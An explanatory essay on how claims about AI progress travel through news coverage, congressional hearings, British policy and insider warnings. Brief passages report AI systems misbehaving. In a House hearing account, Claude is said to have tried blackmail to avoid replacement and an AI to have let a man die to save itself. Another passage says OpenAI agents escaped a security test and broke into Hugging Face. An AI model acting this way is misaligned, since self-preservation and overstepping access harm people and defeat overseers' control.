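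But North American news is negative in general. In a comparison group of articles that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all, 41% were negative, a higher share than among stories about AI. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The adjustment may remove too much, because a cautionary moral is itself likely to make a story sound negative. The coding is also imperfect. Human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant, but the two models' lists of common keywords overlapped only modestly.

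The tone, sourcing and volume of news coverage don't measure its accuracy. A frightening story about mass unemployment next year may greatly overrate AI, while a cheerful one about a handy tool for writing emails may underrate it. JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, but that count measures only attention. To find out whether newsrooms trust insiders too much, researchers would need to collect dated claims from news stories and grade them later, as people now do with forecasts. For now, the best test is to compare each side's arguments with the forecasting record.

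### The case that reporters help to sell AI

In an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Max Read objected mainly to the term AGI. He said it has no agreed, measurable definition and encourages people to imagine a single moment when the machine wakes up. He also pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time let OpenAI leave the partnership once its board declared it had achieved AGI. A journalist who writes as though AGI were real and close therefore does OpenAI a favour. Read doesn't think AI is useless, and says reporters can call it powerful without using the industry's term.

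Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, shows how the meaning of AGI can shift within a single conversation. In Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, AGI first meant AI that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better. It later meant AI that could exceed human abilities "in some cases", and finally systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says the last description would fit a calculator. A listener who remembered the first definition and accepted the evidence for the last would believe far more than the evidence supports. The definition matters because the wording of the question can move forecasts of AGI by decades.

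Salvaggio's own headline has a similar problem. It rests on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about current approaches, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect somebody to find a better one within three years. This result doesn't show that the headline was true, though it probably was, since other surveys suggest that most researchers expect AGI to take much longer than lab leaders say.

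The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI sustains investment and makes present-day harms seem unimportant. It cites Eric Schmidt, who said that people weren't going to organise themselves to solve climate change anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving it. It also compares the enthusiasm to that for the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent about $1 billion with few results.

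Companies clearly gain when investors believe them, but that doesn't make the belief false. The institute also wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI hid the "shallowness" of current models, and it listed FrontierMath among the tests that measure only a narrow ability. That description has held up poorly, at least in mathematics, where AI has since proved famous conjectures. The warning about FrontierMath has held up better, since high scores haven't yet brought large gains in economic output or the cures for cancer that companies talk about.

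*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that such promises keep attracting attention and money because they are too vague and too far in the future to check, a pattern it calls "deep hype". This fits some of what lab leaders say, such as Altman's suggestion that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. It doesn't fit Musk's prediction of "next year" or Anthropic's of late 2026 or early 2027, because anyone can check those dates. Reporters could make deep hype harder by asking for a date, a probability and a definition.

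Technical vocabulary also causes trouble. LaCroix and colleagues point to a well-known paper on "chain of thought", a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The method "elicits reasoning", according to the paper's title, though the text left open whether the model was really reasoning. But reporters who borrow such terms aren't necessarily flattering the companies, as in one headline that LaCroix and colleagues quote, "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse".

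### The case that reporters are too dismissive

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton have argued that sceptics put themselves at risk by underestimating AI. Shakeel Hashim made the case most directly to other journalists in *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 published by Nieman Lab. Hashim recalled that the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about climate change in 1988, and that the press then gave doubters too much space for decades. Hashim feared that journalists were repeating the mistake by dismissing AGI, and asked them to stop calling it a marketing stunt, cover AI much more, and examine what a world with AGI should look like.

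The forecasting record supports much of this. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve between 2022 and 2026, and a reporter who dismissed the labs' expectations as salesmanship would have made a larger mistake than one who took them seriously but added a year to their timelines. But Hashim also reported that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years. Those two years are nearly up, and even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the more aggressive forecasters, is still waiting for AGI. Hashim acknowledged that they could be wrong, and his advice doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

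The climate comparison has some weak points. Hansen worked for the government and had nothing to sell, while the companies with the most to lose encouraged doubt. With AI, the companies making the boldest forecasts are also raising money. Climate scientists also came to agree on the main conclusion, whereas AI experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Giving AI sceptics space is therefore not false balance in the way it became with climate change, although giving equal space to somebody who denied that the models were improving at all would be.

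In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025), himself a sceptic, describes the people worried about AGI as well-meaning professionals whose language leads others to put too much trust in fragile systems. His impression from conferences and policy meetings is that they persuade journalists and lawmakers more easily than sceptics do, because decades of science fiction have prepared the audience. Piper and Pearman found that North American reporters tell more cautionary tales than reporters elsewhere, but the morals that distinguish their stories include greed and bias, so this isn't much evidence that fears of superintelligence have persuaded them.

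Given this record, reporters should probably trust insiders more than sceptics recommend on the direction and pace of technical progress, but less on exact dates, finished products and the economy, even when the same executive discusses all of these in one interview.

### Why good reporters get it wrong

The most obvious pressure on reporters is their need for access. Only the labs can show a reporter an unreleased model or arrange an interview with the person who built it, and a reporter who expects to need them again next month has a reason to be polite. Labs also give reporters early access to material under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The extra few days to read and test can improve a story. But if the terms forbid showing the material to anyone else, independent experts can't comment on it before publication, and every outlet publishes the company's account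 at the same moment. A reporter who waits a week for outside tests will have a better story, but far fewer people will read it.

Many newsrooms also have few people who could check insiders' claims. J. Scott Brennen, who led the 2018 study, noted that publishers had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting. Princeton's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* quotes AI researcher Abeba Birhane as saying that reporters tend to pick "whatever the author or the model producer has said". Doing so is quickest when a reporter has an hour to write about a 200-page technical report.

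Fear of being fooled makes journalists trust AI insiders less. Read asks why anyone should trust the promises about AI when the same industry promised that cryptocurrency would change the world. He also recalls that technology companies persuaded publishers to reorganise around online video, which hurt the business of journalism. The press has reason to be embarrassed about its coverage of the metaverse, the virtual world that Meta promoted in 2021, because only about 11% of that coverage was critical, according to Dodds and colleagues. But the failure of the metaverse is weak evidence about AI, which already has many paying customers. Writers may also be reluctant to believe that a machine could do their job, as Read's interviewer suggested.

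Journalists may not be the best judges of how well they resist AI hype. Kuai (2026) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists for *Navigating the AI Hype*. They rejected the label "media hype" and considered their coverage balanced. Dodds and colleagues, however, describe the same journalists' role as "loyal facilitator" of the state's AI strategy.

### Money from the labs and from their critics

By January 2025, OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press, the *Atlantic* and *Le Monde*, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Some publishers license their archives for use in AI products, and others get grants or free software. Axios accepted OpenAI funding for new local newsrooms in four cities, although its chief executive had complained about media companies "begging OpenAI and Google for money".

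Other grants support the business side of local news. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes $5 million in cash and $5 million in software credits, partly to let big-city newspapers hire AI specialists for two years. In July 2026 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits. In Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), OpenAI's Tom Rubin calls such partnerships part of the company's mission rather than a commercial necessity. The partnerships also create goodwill and get newsrooms used to OpenAI's products.

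The deals seem to affect publishers' legal decisions. Semafor's *Inside the tug of war between AI and news publishers* reported that licensing agreements made it difficult for many members of a publishers' association to take direct action against OpenAI. It is much less clear whether the deals affect the news. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which might give it a motive to attack them. Yet Barakat found heavy reliance on industry voices in a sample from the next three months, and two of the paper's best-known columnists later warned that AGI was close. Similarly, the *Washington Post* was the most critical of the three papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, although its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which sells AI services. More recently, however, Pew Research Center noted an analysis that found that the *Post*'s opinion section had supported data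 centres without disclosing Bezos's business interests.

Comparing the same outlets before and after they signed a deal would provide better evidence than any of these examples. A newspaper can disclose a deal in one sentence. Disclosure matters for personal ties too. Newton tells his audience that his partner works at Anthropic, so they can decide how much to discount what he says about the company.

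Critics of the labs pay for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms for several months and helps pay them. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes Semafor's report that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and also funds Tarbell. Tarbell has also supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Hashim was Tarbell's grants director when he urged newsrooms to expand their AI coverage, and his article mentions its fellowships and grants.

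Tarbell told Semafor that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what fellows write (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Even the Washington Examiner's critical report, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, acknowledged that fellows' stories go through the host newsroom's normal fact-checking. These safeguards can protect a particular story, but donors can still increase the amount of AI risk coverage by paying for more reporters to work on it.

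OpenAI's grants are larger than the known gifts to Tarbell. One of Tarbell's donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave between $100,000 and $1 million. But Tarbell's money pays directly for reporting on AI, while most of OpenAI's grant money pays for other things, so the smaller sum could easily have more influence on what readers learn about AI.

### Eighteen mistakes, and one that isn't on the list

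*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) can help reporters catch many of these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled the list from more than 50 articles in five publications. Their accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, criticises a 2021 *Financial Times* article about software for supervising online exams for quoting almost nobody but the software's creators and leaving out its risks.

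The Sky News report on METR's time-horizon graph is a harder test, because its reporters plainly tried to be careful:

| Pitfall | Sky News report |
|---|---|
| Hyperbole | Present: a researcher's message to friends about a far "more chaotic" world appears near the top |
| Misreporting a study | Present: it says METR found AI getting "twice as good" about every seven months, when METR measured the length of tasks |
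| Performance figures without caveats | Avoided: it explains the 50% success rate and the wide margin of error |
| No discussion of limitations | Avoided: it quotes a METR researcher's worries about the measurements |
| Treating interested parties as neutral | Mostly avoided: METR doesn't sell models, though its staff were discussing their own graph |

The report's other mistake was to say that progress "could just as easily be slowing down", which the earlier results didn't support. Kapoor and Narayanan call their list "a checklist for avoiding hype", and nearly all of it concerns exaggeration. An editor who relied on it would probably have corrected "twice as good" but missed the unsupported claim about a slowdown.

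## How do claims about AI progress reach policymakers?

Officials and legislators learn about AI progress from the news, witnesses at hearings, their own staff, lab leaders in private meetings, and former colleagues who now work at the labs. A few governments also employ people to test the models. Hearings are the easiest of these routes to study because their transcripts let anyone compare what a witness said with what a politician repeated. Private meetings may matter more, but the public often learns little beyond who attended.

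### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony from the 21 witnesses. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted short passages into themes. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed the same three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead because their AI carries American values.

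Leach found that senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, in July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", which was earlier than most forecasters expected and turned out to be too early.

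The study doesn't establish that senators got these beliefs from the witnesses. Leach describes industry representatives laying out ideas and senators taking them up, but in some of the examples the senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said in May 2023 that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. Four months later, William Dally of Nvidia told the subcommittee that the genie was out. Booker may have picked up the phrase from the industry in some other way, or from a newspaper. Leach also quotes representative passages rather than counting them, so we can't tell how often senators kept a qualification.

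Leach writes that ten of 16 participants came from industry, but the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses. It lists eight of them simply as industry, three of whom ran small companies working on deepfakes. Another five had mixed or former ties to the industry. Only two witnesses, Altman and Dario Amodei, were running frontier labs. The last hearing, in September 2024, featured critics with inside experience, including William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, who said AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years.

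### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, where senators heard from experts. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang attended the first, along with union leaders, civil-rights advocates and academics. Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Senator Josh Hawley objected to letting the biggest technology companies advise Congress in private.

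Many of the guests' written statements are public, but the discussions aren't, so nobody can repeat Leach's comparison of what experts said with what senators took from it. The show of hands didn't indicate how fast the guests expected AI to improve. One of the nine forums was about "doomsday scenarios", while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. This agenda suggests that people worried about superintelligence had done little to crowd out other concerns in the Senate that autumn, despite some critics' fears.

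### A House hearing in June 2025

On 25 June 2025 a House committee on competition with China questioned Jack Clark of Anthropic, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall and the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken. Clark gives several versions of Anthropic's forecast for "powerful AI" in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

| When | Clark's forecast |
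|---|---|
| Opening statement | It "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" |
| To Darin LaHood | The end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" |
| To Seth Moulton | Very powerful systems will be built "in single-digit years" |
| To Jill Tokuda | Truly powerful systems will exist "in several years", if Anthropic is right |
| To Ro Khanna | "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" |

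The opening statement describes a possibility, the answer to LaHood is a forecast, and the answer to Moulton would still be correct if the technology arrived in 2033. Members who each wrote down a different one of these statements could have left with very different impressions. The insider supplied all five versions himself, and no journalist or politician had altered them.

None of the members repeated the date; they were much more interested in stories. Clark described an experiment in which Claude, working as an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. He said that the situation was extreme and that Anthropic hadn't seen such behaviour in the real world. Neal Dunn, who cited one of Clark's newsletters, got some details wrong but stressed that it was an experiment. Raja Krishnamoorthi asked about a related test, in which an AI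 let a man die to save itself. When Clark answered that models sometimes did such things in extreme circumstances, Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes", and Clark agreed. Members had five minutes each, which gave them little incentive to wait for qualifications.

Krishnamoorthi also mentioned press reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". A few minutes later Beall, in this case a witness repeating a politician, referred back to this and spoke of the "architects of these systems" buying remote bunkers. Beall may also have had other reports in mind, but appears to have turned one scientist's wish into purchases by several people.

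Tokuda said AI could cost "10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs". Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. Tokuda's version applies the unemployment figure to white-collar jobs and is probably a bit milder than the original. Nathaniel Moran understood that AI systems would "soon" be able to conduct their own research and development. He gave no source, but his claim has held up fairly well, since METR now thinks AI's help explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

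The hearing also contains evidence of less visible routes. Krishnamoorthi knew that Clark had asked Claude to guess what he was leaving out of his diary, because Clark had told members at an earlier meeting. Dunn's question shows that an insider's newsletter had reached him or his staff.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, praised the members' questions and quoted Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The transcript lists 16 of the House's 435 members as present, so the headline is rather broad. The newsletter acknowledged that its optimism might be wishful thinking and noted that Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

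Beall returned in April 2026 for a House roundtable, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, says that Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to fund serious safety research. The headline presented Crane's question as "fears of 'destruction'".

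### Fellows in congressional offices

Members of Congress rely on aides to tell them which claims to take seriously, and few of those aides have technical training. Several charities therefore pay for specialists to spend a year or two in government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) examined fellows placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with money from Open Philanthropy. That foundation, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

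Politico found more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who attended the first Insight Forum, thought the network would turn Congress towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests.

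Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursues no particular policy, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and doesn't send fellows to chosen offices. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot added that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policies, and that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them. Saunders's testimony a year later is an example of such criticism.

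Politico established where the fellows worked, but not what they told people about AI progress. A spokesperson for Senator Todd Young said his fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with his plan to license AI developers, but Blumenthal could have got the idea elsewhere. Altman had recommended licensing at the May 2023 hearing. In an email that April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet.

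"Took over Washington" is a strong claim about a dozen or so fellows. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for *Fortune*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, though Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The critics have a better case about disclosure, because a senator may not know who first paid for an adviser in their office.

Other organisations do the same with less controversy. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) reports that the university's first technology ethics fellows helped develop a White House executive order. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, telling an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed"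 new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. This is better evidence of influence than a list of job titles, although think tank leaders have an incentive to believe their reports matter.

### Moves between government and the labs

Officials also learn about AI from people they used to work with. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic. Former officials like these know whom to call and how to make a technical claim useful to an official. They can also tell a lab what officials are worried about.

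David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, criticised Anthropic on his podcast in 2025 for hiring Biden's staff, part of a broader complaint that the company and the previous administration shared an agenda. That October he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A Daily Beast headline, *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, implied that the staff had joined Anthropic to oppose Trump. At the June 2025 hearing, Ashley Hinson asked Clark how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, given its staff's ties to the Biden administration and Open Philanthropy. Clark replied that the company's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology, and didn't describe any safeguards.

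The question was fair, but it was awkward for Sacks to ask it. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks dismissed the article and said he had followed the government's ethics process. An investor who wants light regulation and a lab employee who wants safety tests can both sincerely hold views that serve their own interests.

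### Altman's previews of Astra

In late July 2026 Altman went to Washington to preview Astra, a family of unreleased OpenAI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane announced the trip in advance, promising "really interesting capabilities", particularly for work. Altman would be describing the models to officials who were then deciding how the government should review new ones. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been in Washington the week before to argue for his own scheme.

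*What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman planned to present the model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, promote teams of agents that do business tasks together, and push for quick approval. Outside mathematicians had already checked the proof, but officials had much less evidence for judging the agents. OpenAI said that its legal, finance and recruiting departments ran more than 85% of their AI work through agents, which measures use rather than results.

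Sam Altman visited US lawmakers soon after OpenAI's agents had escaped a security test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He said he was there to talk about upcoming models, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) lists Senators Bernie Moreno, Jon Husted and Raphael Warnock among those he met on 29 July, and quotes him as saying they discussed the break-in "a little bit". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was due to see both Altman and Jensen Huang that week, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*.

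Altman was also promoting a policy. In June he had urged lawmakers to fund tests at the Commerce Department and reject mandatory approval before release (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). After the July meetings he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). An impressive demonstration could make a senator more worried about AI or more eager to help an American company beat China, and OpenAI could accept either reaction if the senator also supported its preferred law.

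Press reports name the people Altman met but give little information about what those people concluded. In *报道：OpenAI向美国监管机构演示新一代"Astra"AI模型*, 鲍 relayed The Information's report of the demonstration to Chinese investors and added that the meetings should reduce the risk of regulatory trouble for Astra. That may be a sensible interpretation of meetings held to promote the model, but it isn't evidence about the model itself.

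A senator could ask much more precise questions once test results were available. On 10 September Chris Van Hollen wrote to Altman about the first public version, GPT-6 Astra. According to the Chinese technology site TMTPost, he pointed out that tests had shown the model could carry out cyberattacks, and that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, even though OpenAI called Astra one of its safest. He wanted OpenAI to explain the standard it had used to approve the release, and to withdraw the model if it couldn't show that people could monitor it well enough. Later that month, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced the decision.

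### Britain in 2023

Britain offers the best example of insiders' beliefs reaching the top of a government, because much of the sequence is public.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT |
| 29 March | A white paper on AI proposes light regulation and no new regulator |
| 13 April | The *Financial Times* publishes Ian Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" |
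| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |
| September | The taskforce adds "Frontier AI" to its name |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic, and had helped write the annual State of AI Report. In 2018 he had also coined the term "AI nationalism", which Leach borrowed to describe the senators' talk of American values. His essay begins at a dinner in London, where an AI researcher told him that AGI could arrive at any time. Hogarth added that not everyone agreed, and that estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He then argued that a handful of companies were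 racing towards something they didn't understand, and that governments should step in.

The government announced the taskforce a month before Hogarth's essay appeared, so the essay did not lead to it. The taskforce was at first meant largely to make Britain competitive and help people adopt AI. Safety became its main purpose after Hogarth took over, which is better evidence of his influence. The essay presumably helped him get the job, though he was already a well-known investor. The government said he had agreed to steps to address his conflicts of interest.

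The meeting on 24 May offers clearer evidence of influence. The joint statement afterwards listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the *Guardian* reported that Downing Street had never acknowledged an existential risk from AI before. Less than two months earlier, the white paper had treated AI mainly as an opportunity. But Sunak had been hearing the same warning elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google on 1 May, and the open letter calling for a pause was still in the news. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead the world in some field after Brexit. The lab chiefs probably made the warning more credible, but nobody can say how much of the change was due to the meeting.

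British officials preserved the uncertainty much better than the American senators had. Before the summit, the Government Office for Science wrote in a paper that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought it highly unlikely. Sunak said in October that people shouldn't lose sleep over losing control of AI, and that some experts thought it would never happen. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" without giving a date. Much of the difference may be because civil servants had weeks to work on these texts, while a senator at a hearing has to speak on the spot.

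In Britain, more than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They argued that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting, such as workers who could be fired by algorithms. The dispute was over which problems deserved the government's attention, so a reader could agree with the letter and still think superintelligence was five years away.

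### Testers who work for the government

At the time of the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, now called the AI Security Institute. British officials can use it to check what the companies tell them. Its staff test models from several labs, often before release, and can set every model the same tasks. Labs usually can't do this, because they don't have access to their rivals' unreleased models. A minister who hears that a new model is dangerously good at hacking can ask a civil servant whether that's true and how much better it is than the last one. The institute's tests of Mythos provided this kind of information.

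The institute also repeats its tests to track progress over time. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. This claim of fast progress comes from people with no AI product to sell, though it covers only apprentice-level tasks.

The institute still depends on the labs for access. In June 2023 Sunak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised early or priority access to their models, but the promise had no legal force. The following April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything like testing before release. Access later improved, but a company can still choose which version to hand over and when. The tests also concentrate on security risks. Ministers can learn from them what a model does today, but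 much less about what will exist in 2030.

Some of the institute's leaders came from the labs too. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, had worked at OpenAI. They no longer work for a company that sells AI, but they may have kept some of the labs' assumptions. Such a body would be hard to staff without people from the labs, because few others know how to test these models.

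At the June 2025 hearing, Clark asked Congress to build up the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This was useful advice even for people who distrust Anthropic, because it would make officials less dependent on the company's word. But the right officials need access to the models. The Federal Reserve had to warn banks about a model it couldn't test.

### Economists, investors and other rivals

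Many people tell policymakers something different. Economists are among the most respected of them, but politicians can use their work selectively. At the June 2025 hearing Khanna, who was worried about jobs for young graduates, cited Daron Acemoglu's view that the tax code should encourage companies to hire people instead of robots. He did not mention Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years.

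Civil-rights advocates had a strong position in AI policy before ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the critics Politico quoted, had helped write the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt mainly with harms such as discrimination and surveillance. From 2023, the advocates had to compete for attention with people warning about extinction and companies promising cures for cancer.

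Companies that sell or give away open models argue that fears of advanced AI are exaggerated and that strict rules would help China. Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that AI "freaked out" even him. A year later, he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before legislating. Jay Obernolte, his co-chair on the House AI Task Force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies and said that colleagues had become "much more realistic".

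Lieu's question was reasonable whoever prompted it, and advocates of regulation often answered it badly. It became easier to answer in July 2026. Within days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress from different parties introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", The American Bazaar reports. Politico's two headlines also seem somewhat exaggerated. If one network "took over Washington" in October 2023 and its opponents had "the upper hand" the following spring, the first network's control must have been limited.

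Investors spend heavily as well. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI says it is building superintelligence, so Brockman's support shows that an insider can expect very rapid progress and still oppose strict laws. Fortune (2025) covered a different approach, an expo in Washington that promoted former Google chief Eric Schmidt's view of AI as a matter of business, geopolitics and national defence.

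In the Trump administration, some of the officials closest to AI policy rejected short timelines. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said their proponents had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and people still had to give the models goals and check their work. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong".

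Sacks described the market of August 2025 fairly accurately. But *AI 2027*, the best-known of the forecasts he was attacking, predicted that AI would not take over its own development until 2027, so a close race in 2025 could hardly refute it. Similar scores don't rule out fast progress either, because several companies can speed up together. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which is evidence that some acceleration was under way, though it doesn't show that one company will leave the rest behind. Sacks had better access to the labs than almost any other official, but he still drew a firm conclusion two years before the forecast could be tested.

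## What happens when insiders warn the public?

Since 2023, people who build advanced AI have repeatedly warned the public through open letters and resignations. Most warnings led to a few days of headlines and a modest official response. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a far larger audience, and within four days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development should slow down. President Trump disagreed. Many people also heard a more definite warning than the one Coxon's colleagues had confirmed.

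### Eight warnings since 2023

| Date | Warning | Who spoke | Reach | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking labs to pause for six months | About 1,000 people at first, mostly outsiders | More than 30,000 signatures in the end | Twelve members of the European Parliament called for a global summit; no government ordered a pause |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | Hinton | Worldwide news coverage | The White House and Downing Street met lab chiefs that month, but other warnings were in the news too |
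| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | More than 350 people at first, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Worldwide news coverage | Rishi Sunak said his government was looking at the issue "very carefully" |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | Leike, who co-led a safety team | 6.1 million views | Five senators questioned OpenAI about its safety commitments in July |
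| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous | International news coverage | Senators introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025 |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic | Sharma, who led a safeguards team | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Very little |
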